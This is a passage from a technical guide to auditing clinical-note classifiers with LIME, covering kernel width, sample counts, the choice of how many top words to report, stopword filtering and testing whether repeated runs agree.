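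Their stability figures at narrow widths can also mislead. With 1,024 samples per image, the overlap between top-20 lists from different seeds was 0.998 at a width of 0.25 and 0.772 at 0.5, where 1 means identical lists. By their formula, GLIME-BINOMIAL removes any given patch with a probability of about one in nine million at a width of 0.25. Almost every sample is therefore the untouched image, so runs can agree perfectly without learning anything.

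Users of GLIME-BINOMIAL still have to decide how local an explanation should be by choosing a width, but sampling nearby copies directly would make that choice easier to understand. An auditor could remove each word with probability 0.1 and weight all copies equally, so that "local" means "with about 10% of the words missing". In the oxygen example, this gives "oxygen" a weight of −0.13, which has the right sign and is closer to its true effect of −0.2. The standard package does not offer this, so the auditor would have to replace its sampler and then test the result on clinical notes.

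### Running the audit at several widths

There is no established rule for choosing the width, so a practical approach is to run LIME at two or three widths and report the words whose weights change sign. Widths of 10, 25 and 50 in the code cover a useful range, from an average loss of 14% of the words at 10 to 42% at 50.

This need not take any more queries to the classifier. The width affects only the weights of the perturbed notes, so with the same random seed all three runs use the same copies, and the auditor can store the classifier's answers after the first run:

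```python
weights = {}
for width in (10, 25, 50):
    explainer = LimeTextExplainer(
        kernel_width=width,
        feature_selection="none",
        random_state=7)
    result = explainer.explain_instance(
        note, cached_classifier, num_samples=5000)
    weights[width] = dict(result.as_map()[1])
```

`cached_classifier` looks up the stored probabilities for any text it has already classified, and the 1 in the last line is the index of the class under study. According to LIME's documentation, setting `feature_selection` to "none" makes the surrogate use all the words, so each word has a weight at every width. If we compared three top-ten lists instead, a word missing from one list would have no weight at that width.

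Words with weights near zero will change sign by chance, so the comparison should cover only words that rank in the top k for at least one width. The auditor should also repeat the comparison with a few other seeds. Repetition matters most for the narrow kernel, because an effective sample of 1,600 for a note with 400 distinct words is only four perturbed notes per word. If a word is negative at width 10 and positive at width 25 for every seed, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

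For such a word, the audit report should give the weight at each width and not describe the word as raising or lowering the prediction. The auditor can then delete the word from the full note and see which way the probability moves. In the oxygen example, one extra query would show that the default setting gave the wrong sign.

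## How many perturbed notes are needed

The perturbation count, n, controls how close the weights from a single run come to their limiting values. An auditor needs to know how large n must be because each extra perturbed note requires another query to the classifier.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In their convergence theorem, Mardaoui and Garreau gave a value of n that is always sufficient. Let ε be the largest acceptable error, measured as the length of the vector of errors in all the weights, and let η be the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − η whenever

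n ≥ C · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width (0.25 by default) and C is a constant of about 12 billion.

For a note with 100 distinct words at the default width, d⁹ is 10¹⁸ and the exponential is about 10⁶⁹. With ε and η both at 0.05, the theorem requires about 10¹⁰¹ perturbed notes, but there are only about 10³⁰ different ways to remove words from such a note.

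The bound is too large to help in choosing n because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. For example, it bounds the kernel weights from below by the weight of an empty note, which is about 0.0003 at the default width. Mardaoui and Garreau suspected that the dependence on d was also too pessimistic. In their experiments with restaurant reviews, the word weights matched the theory about as well for a text with 52 distinct words as for one with 29. The word weights varied greatly between runs at n = 50 but were close to the predicted values at n = 8,000.

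### The standard error of a weight

A more useful figure is the standard error, the typical distance between a word's weight in one run and its limiting value. Mardaoui and Garreau do not give one, but it can be derived from the covariance matrix in their proof. The rule below is a new, unpublished approximation.

Suppose a perturbed note keeps a share r of its words. In a long note, any given word then survives with probability of about r, so its presence varies between such copies with variance r(1 − r). Only this variation separates the effect of the word from the effect of shortening the text. The calculation needs two averages of r(1 − r) over LIME's perturbed notes:

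- A, in which each perturbed note counts by its kernel weight, is 0.084 at the default width.
- B, in which each counts by the square of its kernel weight, is 0.057.

If σ is the typical size of the surrogate's error on a perturbed note, then

standard error ≈ σ√B / (A√n) ≈ 2.9σ/√n

With σ = 0.15 and the default n of 5,000, the standard error is about 0.006. Halving it takes four times as many perturbed notes.

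To rank two words reliably, the auditor has to tell their weights apart. The errors in the two weights are nearly independent, so the variance of the difference is twice that of a single weight. If the limiting weights differ by Δ, the required count is

n ≈ 16.4 σ²z²/Δ²

where z sets the confidence. At z = 2, a run puts the two words in the right order about 98% of the time. The table gives the counts for σ = 0.15 and z = 2, with the same calculation repeated for a narrower and a wider kernel:

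| Difference between the weights, Δ | Width 10 | Width 25 (default) | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 600 | 450 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 3,700 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |

In practice, σ may be smaller at width 10, because a linear surrogate often fits better over a smaller neighbourhood. This would offset part of the increase in the number of perturbed notes needed.

The rule assumes that n is far larger than d, that the surrogate uses every word, and that the surrogate's errors are about the same size on all perturbed notes. The last assumption is the most doubtful. It can be checked with a long note and a toy classifier that returns 0.7 if both "chest" and "pain" are present and 0.1 otherwise. With whole-word features and the default width, σ is 0.13. For a word the classifier ignores, the rule agrees with the exact large-sample standard error to within 2%. For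 "chest", the exact value is 26% higher than the rule predicts, because the surrogate makes larger errors on perturbed notes that have lost one of the two words than on those that keep both. An auditor would need about 1.6 times as many perturbed notes to make up for this, so the rule is better treated as a minimum for the words that matter most.

Word selection also adds variation. If a different tenth word enters the list, refitting the surrogate to the selected words can change the weights of the other nine.

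### Why long notes need more

The rule does not include the number of distinct words, which hardly changes the standard error for a fixed σ as long as n is much larger than d. Long notes need more perturbed notes mainly because their weights are smaller and closer together.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.7 for a full note and 0.1 for an empty one, and each word contributes separately. The weights must then add up to 0.6. In an incident report with 30 distinct words, the average weight is 0.02, and in a discharge summary with 400 it is 0.0015. The weights for real classifiers are less even, but the gaps between neighbouring words in the ranking still tend to shrink as the note gets longer. If every gap is a tenth as large, recovering the same ranking takes 100 times as many perturbed notes.

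A long note also contains more words that can enter the list by chance. At the default settings and σ = 0.15, the largest chance weight is typically about 0.014 among 30 irrelevant words and about 0.019 among 400. A word with a true weight of 0.015 could easily lose its place on the list to one that the classifier ignores.

Giving each occurrence of a word its own weight makes both problems worse. According to ELI5, larger samples may also be needed when the features are single characters.

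The rule underestimates the standard error when n is not much larger than d. With 400 distinct words and n = 1,000, the effective sample is only about 660 perturbed notes, and the surrogate has 401 parameters to fit. The true standard error could then be more than 50% larger than the rule's estimate. Using an n of at least 10d avoids most of this problem.

The ridge penalty is a smaller concern. At the default settings, it shrinks the differences between weights by only about 0.2%, even in a long note. At n = 50, it shrinks them by about a fifth. This may explain why Mardaoui and Garreau's runs with 50 perturbed texts gave smaller weights for linear models than their theory predicted. They tentatively attributed the gap to the penalty.

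### An experiment with different counts

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how much explanations change with n. They trained three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on each of three datasets: film reviews, short descriptions of symptoms labelled with a diagnosis, and short texts from a dataset on gender bias. They then explained a sample of texts with n between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one for the same text at n = 5,000.

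| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Average similarity to n = 5,000 | Lowest similarity | Count they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% | 4,500 |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% | 2,500 |
| Gender-bias texts | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% | 1,500 |

The explanations of the longest texts changed the most. For film reviews, even small changes in n produced clearly different explanations when n was below 4,000. Above 4,000, adding more perturbed texts made less and less difference. Burger and colleagues concluded that n should be chosen to suit the dataset, and that earlier work with n = 500 had greatly overestimated LIME's instability.

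However, their chosen counts are weak evidence that the weights had settled. The explanation at n = 5,000 also comes from a random draw, so comparing it with one at another n mixes the effect of the count with the effect of the seed. If the draws are independent, the variance of the difference between the two sets of weights is proportional to 1/n + 1/5,000. Raising n from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts this variance to a third, but raising n without limit would cut it only to a sixth. The similarity therefore levels off even if the reference explanation is still far from its limit. Repeated runs at the same n separate the two effects, and Burger and colleagues also measured such a baseline.

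They used ELI5's version of LIME, which has different default features and sample weights from the original. Its default surrogate is a logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which can add more randomness. Their perturbation counts may therefore not apply to the original package.

The discharge summaries in an audit are usually much longer than 230 tokens, and the experiment provides little evidence about perturbation counts above the default. Burger and colleagues left higher counts for future work because of the computing time. They chose the lowest counts that looked stable partly because their main experiments required many explanations of every text.

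### Letting the results decide when to stop

A fixed number of perturbed samples wastes queries on easy notes and is too small for difficult ones. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) is a version of LIME that adds perturbed samples until its choice of features passes a statistical test.

They first showed the problem on a dataset of 30 measurements taken from breast tumours. They trained a random forest to separate benign from malignant tumours and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 perturbed samples in each run. Only three features appeared in the top five every time, and their order varied between runs.

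S-LIME selects features one at a time with the lasso path, a procedure that repeatedly adds the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. It works as follows:

1. Draw an initial set of perturbed samples, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and query the classifier.

2. Find the two features most correlated with the surrogate's remaining error. Call their average products with that error ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, with ĉ₁ the larger.

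3. Test whether the leading feature would probably lead again in a fresh run. The condition is ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n), where s² is the estimated variance of the difference between the two products for a single sample, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

4. If the lead passes the test, add the feature and look for the next one. If it fails, calculate a larger n, draw more samples and start the selection again.

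5. Stop when k features have passed, or when n reaches a preset maximum. At the maximum, S-LIME makes its selection without further tests.

The third step includes a factor of 2 because the fresh run would also have random error. The new count in the fourth step is n multiplied by (Z/Z′)², where Z′ is the value the observed lead reached. For example, if n is 1,000 and the lead reached 0.8, the next count is 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200.

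On the tumour data, with a maximum of 10,000 samples, S-LIME chose the same top four features in all 20 repeated runs. Fifth place still varied between two features with almost equal effects. S-LIME caps the number of samples because no reasonable number can separate two features that matter equally.

Zhou and colleagues also explained a neural network that predicted sepsis from intensive-care records. Each patient had 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features, about as many as the distinct words in a long discharge summary. With 1,000 samples, the average overlap (1 means identical lists) between top-five lists from different LIME runs was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. With S-LIME, it rose to 1.0 and 0.78.

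In this comparison, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, while ordinary LIME used 1,000. The results therefore show that explaining a model with 600 features can require far more than 1,000 samples, but not that S-LIME does better than ordinary LIME with an equally large fixed count.

Another reason for caution with clinical notes is that Zhou and colleagues did not test S-LIME on text. The method's test also compares only the top two candidates at each step, although hundreds of words could be close behind. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction but did not use it, because it is conservative and they saw no loss of performance without it. Finally, the LIME package uses the lasso path only if the user sets `feature_selection` to `"lasso_path"`. For a list of ten words, it picks those with the largest weights by default. An auditor can still apply the idea by checking whether the gap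 in weight between the tenth and eleventh words is large compared with its standard error.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME that gives each weight a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability, such as 95%. A narrower interval means a more precise weight. BayesLIME uses the remaining uncertainty to estimate how many more perturbed samples to draw and to choose samples that should make the weights converge faster. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart that needs no prior distribution.

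Intervals can be easier to use than a pass or fail at each step, because the auditor can decide in advance how precise the weights have to be. The standard-error rule then gives a rough estimate of how many perturbed notes are needed. A 95% interval extends about 5.6σ/√n on either side of the weight, so an interval of ±0.01 with σ = 0.15 takes about 7,000 notes.

These methods deal only with random error. In the earlier oxygen example, the limiting weight has the wrong sign, so a narrow interval around it would make that sign look certain.

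### Counts in published work and software

The counts in use range from 25 to 100,000:

| Source | Used for | Perturbation count |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, `Lime` class | Software default | 25 or 50 |
| Captum, `LimeBase` class | Software default | 50 |
| Interpreto | Software default | 100 |
| Miok and colleagues | One invented clinical note | 500 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ordinary LIME | Tumour measurements and intensive-care records | 1,000 |
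| Burger and colleagues | Short texts and film reviews | 1,500 to 4,500 |
| LIME package and ELI5 | Software default | 5,000 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Simulated experiments on product reviews | 15,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues, S-LIME | Tumour measurements and intensive-care records | Up to 10,000 and 100,000 |

Miok and colleagues used their 500 perturbed notes to see how the classifier responded to broken text, a task that does not require precise weights. They do not say how many perturbed notes they used to explain real discharge summaries, so a reader can't tell how much of the instability they describe would disappear with more of them.

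Captum is a library for explaining PyTorch models. Its documentation page, *LIME*, lists two different defaults for the number of perturbed samples in the `Lime` class, 25 in the function signature and 50 in the description. Both are far too small for a clinical note with one feature per word. With 400 words and 50 perturbed notes, infinitely many sets of weights fit the classifier's outputs exactly, so the regularization penalty largely determines which words appear in the explanation.

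Captum's default surrogate is a lasso regression with a penalty of 1.0. Lasso sets small weights to exactly zero, and this penalty is strong enough to make every weight zero if the classifier's output is a probability. An auditor who uses Captum therefore has to lower the penalty as well as raise the number of perturbed notes.

### What the queries cost

The cost of an explanation is roughly n times the cost of one query. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* reports query times for social media posts with inputs of 256 tokens. The time for 5,000 queries follows by multiplication:

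| Classifier | Time per text | Time for n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 10–11 ms | About 50 seconds |
| DistilBERT | 11–12 ms | About 1 minute |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 21–23 ms | Just under 2 minutes |
| DeBERTa with an extra recurrent layer | 25–27 ms | Just over 2 minutes |
| Ensemble of all four | 47–51 ms | About 4 minutes |

Explaining 200 notes with 5,000 perturbed notes each takes seven and a half hours at 27 ms per query. A transformer does at least four times as much computation on 1,024 tokens as on 256, so the same audit could take more than a day on longer notes.

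If the language model is behind a paid API, the cost depends mainly on the number of tokens sent. Suppose a note has 1,000 tokens, the instructions add 200, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens. If LIME deletes words, the average perturbed note has about 500 tokens, so 5,000 queries use 3.5 million tokens and cost $3.50. Masking keeps each perturbed note at full length, which raises the cost to at least $6. Two runs on each of 200 notes would cost $1,400 with deletion and at least $2,400 with masking.

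If the interface returns only a label instead of a probability, the output jumps between 0 and 1, and the surrogate's errors are usually much larger. If σ rose from 0.15 to 0.45, the required count would be nine times as large. A model whose output varies for the same text also increases σ.

Very short notes need few classifier queries to explain precisely. A report with ten distinct words has only 1,023 different perturbed copies under whole-word deletion. If the auditor stores the classifier's output for each copy, LIME needs no further queries once it has drawn them all, even if n is 100,000 or more.

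### Choosing n for a note

A practical way to choose n is to start with two pilot runs, use them to estimate the random error, then add runs until the top words stop changing. Each pilot run should have at least 1,000 perturbed notes, or ten times the number of distinct words if that is larger.

The two runs should differ only in their seed and should give a weight to every word. Most words in a long note have about the same standard error, so the auditor can estimate it by comparing all the weights at once:

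```python
import numpy as np

def run(seed, n):
    explainer = LimeTextExplainer(
        feature_selection="none",
        random_state=seed)
    result = explainer.explain_instance(
        note, classifier, num_samples=n)
    return np.array([w for _, w in sorted(result.as_map()[1])])

n_pilot = 4000
first, second = run(1, n_pilot), run(2, n_pilot)
error = np.sqrt(np.mean((first - second) ** 2) / 2)
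sigma = error * np.sqrt(n_pilot) / 2.9

gap = 0.02
n_needed = 16.4 * sigma**2 * 2**2 / gap**2
```

Here `error` is the standard error of a weight in one pilot run, and `gap` is the difference Δ the auditor wants to resolve. The constants 2.9 and 16.4 apply to the default kernel width.

One choice for Δ is the difference in weight between the last word on the list and the first word left off it. For example, suppose a discharge summary has 400 distinct words and σ is 0.15. Averaged over the two pilot runs, the tenth word has a weight of 0.031 and the eleventh 0.024. Resolving a gap of 0.007 takes about 30,000 perturbed notes, or nearly 50,000 with the factor of 1.6 for words that the classifier relies on. At 27 ms per query, 50,000 queries take more than 20 minutes.

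The estimated gap is uncertain too. In this example, the standard error of the difference between two weights, averaged over both pilot runs, is also about 0.007, so the true gap could be close to zero. If the exact order is not worth running more perturbed notes, the auditor can set Δ to the smallest difference that would affect the audit's conclusions, such as 0.02, and report words whose weights differ by less than that as tied.

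The auditor can then double the total number of perturbed notes until the list stabilizes. Earlier runs count toward the total, because the average of several runs with different seeds is about as precise as one run with the same total number of notes. In the example, the two pilot runs total 8,000 notes. Two more runs of 4,000 bring the total to 16,000, and another four bring it to 32,000.

A reasonable rule is to stop when the same k words have stayed on the list through two doublings in a row. Some of this agreement is automatic because each average includes all the earlier runs, so the final list still needs a check against completely new runs. It also helps to set a maximum count in advance. If two words are still changing places at that count, the audit report should give both weights with their standard errors and leave their order undecided.

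## How many top words to report

An auditor has to choose k before they can wait for the top k words to settle. In the LIME package, k affects how the software selects words and what weights it gives them, so a list of six words is not always the first six words of a list of seven.

### What changes between six words and seven

By default, LIME selects words with one method when k is 6 or less and another when k is larger. LIME's source code shows how each works.

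When k is 6 or less, the software uses forward selection by default. It fits a separate regression for each word in the note and keeps the word that gives the highest weighted R². It then repeats the process, adding each remaining word in turn to those already kept, until it has k words. For a note with 400 distinct words and k = 6, this takes 2,385 regressions. According to the documentation, the method requires a lot of computation when k is high, which is probably why the default changes above 6.

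When k is 7 or more, the software fits a single regression to all the words and takes the k words with the largest absolute weights.

In both cases, it then fits a new regression to the chosen words alone. This regression produces the printed weights and the R², so an auditor comparing the surrogate fit of two notes needs to use the same k for both. The R version of the package, lime, has the same threshold of six and also refits.

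### How omitted words change the printed weights

As in the earlier sepsis example, a perturbed note that has kept one word is more likely to have kept any other word too. Refitting would do little harm if each word were kept or removed independently of the others.

The size of this correlation follows from formulas that Mardaoui and Garreau derived for the sampling scheme. In a long note at the default kernel width, a given word is present in 70.5% of the perturbed notes, counted by kernel weight. Two given words are both present in 53.8%, compared with 49.7% if they were independent. The correlation is therefore

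ρ = (0.538 − 0.497) / (0.705 × 0.295) ≈ 0.20

When the surrogate omits a word, the words it keeps can partly stand in for it. Every pair of words has the same correlation, so all k kept words take an equal share. If the omitted words have weights that add up to S in the all-word fit, each kept word gains

ρS / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This holds for a large number of perturbed notes and ignores the small ridge penalty. For S = 0.2, the gains are:

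| Kernel width | Correlation ρ | Gain per word, k = 5 | Gain per word, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 25 (default) | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.027 | 0.016 |

A gain of 0.014 is more than twice the standard error of a weight at the default settings, and it is positive for every word on the list. With k = 10, a word whose weight is −0.010 in the all-word fit would appear in the printed list as +0.004. Using more perturbed notes would not reduce this error, because it is not random.

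Refitting usually makes the words that support the prediction look stronger and the words that count against it look weaker. This happens when the classifier gives the predicted class a much higher probability for the full note than for a nearly empty one, because the weights for that class then usually add up to a positive number.

### An example with both effects

Suppose a classifier predicts a long stay from a discharge summary with 400 distinct words. In the all-word fit, the ten largest weights are those in the next two tables, and the other 390 words add up to +0.20. The formula above gives the weights that the software would print for k = 6 and k = 7 with a very large number of perturbed notes:

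| Word | All-word fit | Printed for k = 6 | Printed for k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracheostomy | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| sepsis | 0.096 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| ventilated | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| dialysis | 0.067 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| independent | −0.052 | not listed | −0.032 |
| delirium | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| rehabilitation | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

"Independent" has the fifth-largest weight, but forward selection leaves it out of a list of six. After the first four words are selected, the remaining words still have a total weight of about +0.25, and part of this is added to the weight of whichever word the software tries next. This shrinks "independent" from −0.052 to −0.019 and raises "delirium" from 0.047 to 0.069. "Rehabilitation" then takes sixth place for the same reason. An auditor who asked for six words would see only reasons for a long stay and would miss the strongest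 reason against one on every run.

Asking for seven words brings "independent" back, but in last place and with less than two thirds of its weight.

### Fitting all the words first

The auditor can avoid both problems by fitting the surrogate to every word and shortening the list afterwards:

```python
explainer = LimeTextExplainer(
    feature_selection="none",
    random_state=7)
result = explainer.explain_instance(
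    note, classifier, num_samples=5000)
top_words = result.as_list()[:10]
```

With `feature_selection="none"`, the software ignores `num_features` and returns every word, ordered by absolute weight. Because the regression includes every word, the weights don't absorb the effects of omitted words, and reporting six words instead of ten only shortens the list. This setting requires no extra queries to the classifier, but n still has to be well above the number of distinct words.

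Refitting the surrogate on only the k selected words gives the best linear approximation that uses those words, and it suits Ribeiro and colleagues' aim of a surrogate short enough for a person to read in full. A list shortened from the all-word fit does not give that best approximation, and its R² describes the surrogate with all 400 words. But the all-word fit is the better source for a claim about a single word, such as that "independent" lowers the predicted probability by about 0.05. The audit report can also give the total weight of the words left off the list, so that a reader knows how much of the surrogate is missing.

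### Near ties

The all-word fit still has random error, which matters most at the end of the list, where the weights are close together. Suppose the weights in the example are averages over four runs of 5,000 perturbed notes, with σ = 0.15. The standard error is then about 0.003, or 0.004 for the words the classifier relies on most. A gap between neighbouring weights is clear if it exceeds twice the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

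| Rank | Word | Weight | Standard error | Gap to the next word | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tracheostomy | 0.118 | 0.004 | 0.022 | Yes |
| 2 | sepsis | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.005 | No |
| 3 | ventilated | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.024 | Yes |
| 4 | dialysis | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 5 | independent | −0.052 | 0.003 | 0.005 | No |
| 6 | delirium | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.014 | Yes |
| 7 | rehabilitation | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.004 | No |
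| 8 | mobile | −0.029 | 0.003 | 0.003 | No |
| 9 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.002 | No |
| 10 | drain | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.001 | No |

The gaps are differences between absolute weights, and the eleventh word, "daily", has a weight of 0.023. If these were the true weights, "drain" would rank above "daily" in only about 55% of single runs at the default n, so its place in the top ten is close to chance. "Delirium" would rank above "rehabilitation" in about 95% of runs.

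The last clear gap comes after "delirium", so the auditor would report six words. Their order is only partly settled, so the report should show two ties, one between "sepsis" and "ventilated" and the other between "independent" and "delirium". Setting `num_features=6` would not produce this list, because the software would switch to forward selection and drop "independent".

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a formal basis for this kind of cut. One of its tests checks whether the K highest-scoring features really are the top K, regardless of order. Another works down from the top and stops at the first rank it cannot confirm. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the comparison reduces to an ordinary two-sided test of the gap between two scores, similar to the one in the table. Having many other candidates does not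 require a stricter threshold.

Their results suggest that short lists will be common. They applied the test of successive ranks to SHAP scores for a neural network trained on German credit data with 20 features. At a 5% error rate, the test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases. At 20%, it confirmed a median of two ranks. They also tested LIME, but on tables with 12 to 30 features and with a modified version of S-LIME, so nobody has yet shown how many ranks the test would confirm for a discharge summary.

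Checking several gaps to find the last clear one raises the chance that one of them looks clear by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker give a similar warning about testing many ranks at once. A set of runs with new seeds is a simple check on the chosen cutoff.

### Rules for choosing k

Clinical studies usually fix k in advance. In *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* (2023), Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues took the five most important words from each of their Dutch MRI reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. They scaled the five scores to add up to 1 and measured how much of the total fell on words that a radiologist considered valid, so their result depends partly on the choice of five. Miok and colleagues looked at the top ten words in discharge summaries. Little evidence supports either number. The guide to the R package lime recommends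 fewer than ten but labels this a "personal opinion".

A fixed k is easy to state and keeps the auditor from lengthening or shortening a list to make it look better. But it ignores the weights, so it can exclude words that score almost as high as the last one listed and include words that score far below the important ones (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*). In the example, k = 5 puts the cutoff between "independent" and "delirium", which are nearly tied, and k = 10 adds four words whose places are uncertain. The choice of k also affects comparisons between explanations. According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), a k that is too high adds unimportant words while "artificially boosting agreement between methods".

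Kamp and colleagues propose setting k, the number of top words to report, separately for each text. They count a word as a peak if its score is higher than the scores on either side and above the average for the text. They then set k to the number of peaks. They tested this on pairs of sentences averaging 21 tokens, using six explanation methods including LIME. The average k was 4.5 for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for a gradient-based method, while human annotators highlighted about four words.

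This rule is unlikely to work for long clinical notes. If the weights of 400 word occurrences were only random error, about 117 of them would count as peaks. The rule also needs a separate weight for each occurrence, and it would drop either "chest" or "pain" when they are adjacent. According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, earlier methods of this kind do not explicitly account for negative scores, which in a clinical note often belong to words that are evidence against a diagnosis.

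A cut at the last clear gap adapts to each note and does not depend on word order, but it measures precision, not importance. With about 370,000 perturbed notes, even the gap of 0.002 between "1" and "drain" would become clear, and the list would grow though the added words mattered no more than before. The audit report therefore has to give n along with k. A minimum weight, such as 0.02, can keep trivial words out however precise the estimates are.

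Another option is to report the words that appear in the top k in most runs, for example in at least nine out of ten. This requires no standard errors and is easy to explain to clinicians, but it requires a preliminary k for each run, and ten runs are too few to apply the threshold reliably. A word that appears in the top k in 80% of all possible runs would still meet the nine-in-ten threshold about 38% of the time.

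For most audits, a reasonable compromise is to set a maximum of ten words before looking at any results, then cut each list at its last clear gap. If no gap is clear, auditors can report that the run did not separate the leading words. Even a well-separated list may be longer than necessary, since in deletion tests, often only the first few words affect the prediction.

### Removing stopwords

Word lists for clinical notes often contain stopwords, common words such as "was" and "or" that many text-processing programs discard. Removing them after the fit makes the list easier to read without changing the other weights, but it can remove the evidence the auditor is looking for.

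The top words for the equipment report from Chen and colleagues were "our", "handle" and "or". A stopword filter would leave only "handle", a sensible word for an equipment problem, so the classifier would appear to have passed. Chen and colleagues kept the stopwords. Their lists of the five most common influential words for each event type included "was", "not" and "till", and they concluded that the classifier did not always rely on relevant words.

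"Not" is a doubtful example of an irrelevant word, because a pump that was not working differs from one that was. Standard English stopword lists include "no" and "not", and a list built from the most frequent words in clinical notes could easily add "denies". In *O2 supplementation disambiguation in clinical narratives to support retrospective COVID-19 studies*, Abdulnazar, Kugic and colleagues (2024) kept the stopwords when they trained classifiers to tell from lines of German discharge summaries whether a patient had received extra oxygen. One line in the class without extra oxygen includes "kein O2 Bedarf" (no oxygen requirement). If LIME listed all three words for such a line, a filter that hid "kein" would leave "oxygen requirement" as the apparent reason for predicting that the patient had not received extra oxygen.

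Filters that also discard numbers, punctuation and single characters can hide other artefacts. They would remove the "1" that made Jaotombo and colleagues suspect their classifier was using drug doses, and the underscores that Miok and colleagues found in MIMIC-IV summaries.

If stopwords are removed before training, the classifier never receives them and cannot rely on them. Rietberg and colleagues did this, and also removed numbers and single-character words. Losing negations may still make such a classifier worse, but LIME's list does not hide that loss. If the auditor instead drops stopwords only from the surrogate, while LIME still deletes them from the perturbed notes, their effects shift the weights of the remaining words, as happens with a small k.

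If readers need a filtered list, the auditor should choose the cutoff before filtering and not replace the words the filter removes. Otherwise, removing "1" from the ten words in the example would bring in "daily", which would be listed only because "1" was hidden. Negations should stay on the list, and the audit record should include the unfiltered version. A line under the filtered list can give the hidden words and their weights, so that a reader who sees "handle" also sees "our" and "or".

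## Testing whether repeated runs agree

A list of top words, whatever its length, is evidence about the classifier only if another run would produce much the same list. Run-to-run stability is how closely LIME's explanations of the same note agree when only the random seed differs. To test it, the auditor runs LIME several times with different seeds and compares the results.

### What a fixed seed does

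A fixed seed lets a colleague reproduce the word list exactly, but the list still comes from one random set of perturbed texts. If "drain" ranked tenth by chance, it will rank tenth again with the same seed, and only runs with other seeds can reveal this.

An auditor can make each run reproducible by creating a new `LimeTextExplainer` for it with its own recorded seed. The LIME package starts its stream of random numbers when the auditor creates the explainer, and each explanation uses up part of the stream. Two calls on the same explainer therefore draw different perturbed notes, even with a fixed seed.

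DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, removes the randomness. According to Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, it skips the sampling step and fits the surrogate to training cases chosen by clustering and a nearest-neighbour search. They warn that the surrogate may be a bad approximation where training cases are sparse. This is a serious limitation for clinical text, because few other notes share most of their words with a given 400-word discharge summary.

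DLIME gives the same answer every time by design, so agreement between its runs is no more informative than agreement between LIME runs with the same seed. Its answer still depends on which notes are in the training data. An auditor can test this by running DLIME on random subsets of the training notes and comparing the word lists the same way as lists from different seeds.

### Checking the classifier first

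Runs can also disagree because the classifier returns different probabilities for the same text. To check, the auditor can submit the original note and a few perturbed notes 20 times each, with caching turned off, and record the largest difference in probability between repeats of the same note. A model on the hospital's own computer should return the same probability to several decimal places each time. If it does not, one likely cause is that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, is still active.

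A hosted language model may return different probabilities for identical text even at its least random setting. The provider's servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the rounding inside the model. The provider may also replace the model during an audit.

Small random differences in the classifier's output do little harm. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the surrogate's typical error is 0.15, the combined error is √(0.15² + 0.05²), or 0.158, and the auditor needs about 11% more perturbed notes for the same precision. A change of model is worse, because averaging over more perturbed notes doesn't remove its effect. Sending the same few notes at the start and end of each session would reveal the change.

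### Comparing two word lists

Suppose two runs on the same note return these top five words:

- Run 1: pain, chest, troponin, admit, no
- Run 2: chest, pain, troponin, dyspnea, no

Troponin is a protein that signals heart damage, and dyspnea is breathlessness. The lists share four words and contain six distinct words in total.

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | shared words / k | 4/5 = 0.80 |
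| Jaccard index | shared words / words in either list | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)) | 0.80 |
| Kendall correlation | (C − D) / (C + D) | (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | given below | 0.69 |

For the two correlations, m is the number of shared words, and δ is the difference between a word's ranks in the two runs, with only the shared words ranked. C is the number of word pairs that both runs put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Here only "pain" and "chest" change places.

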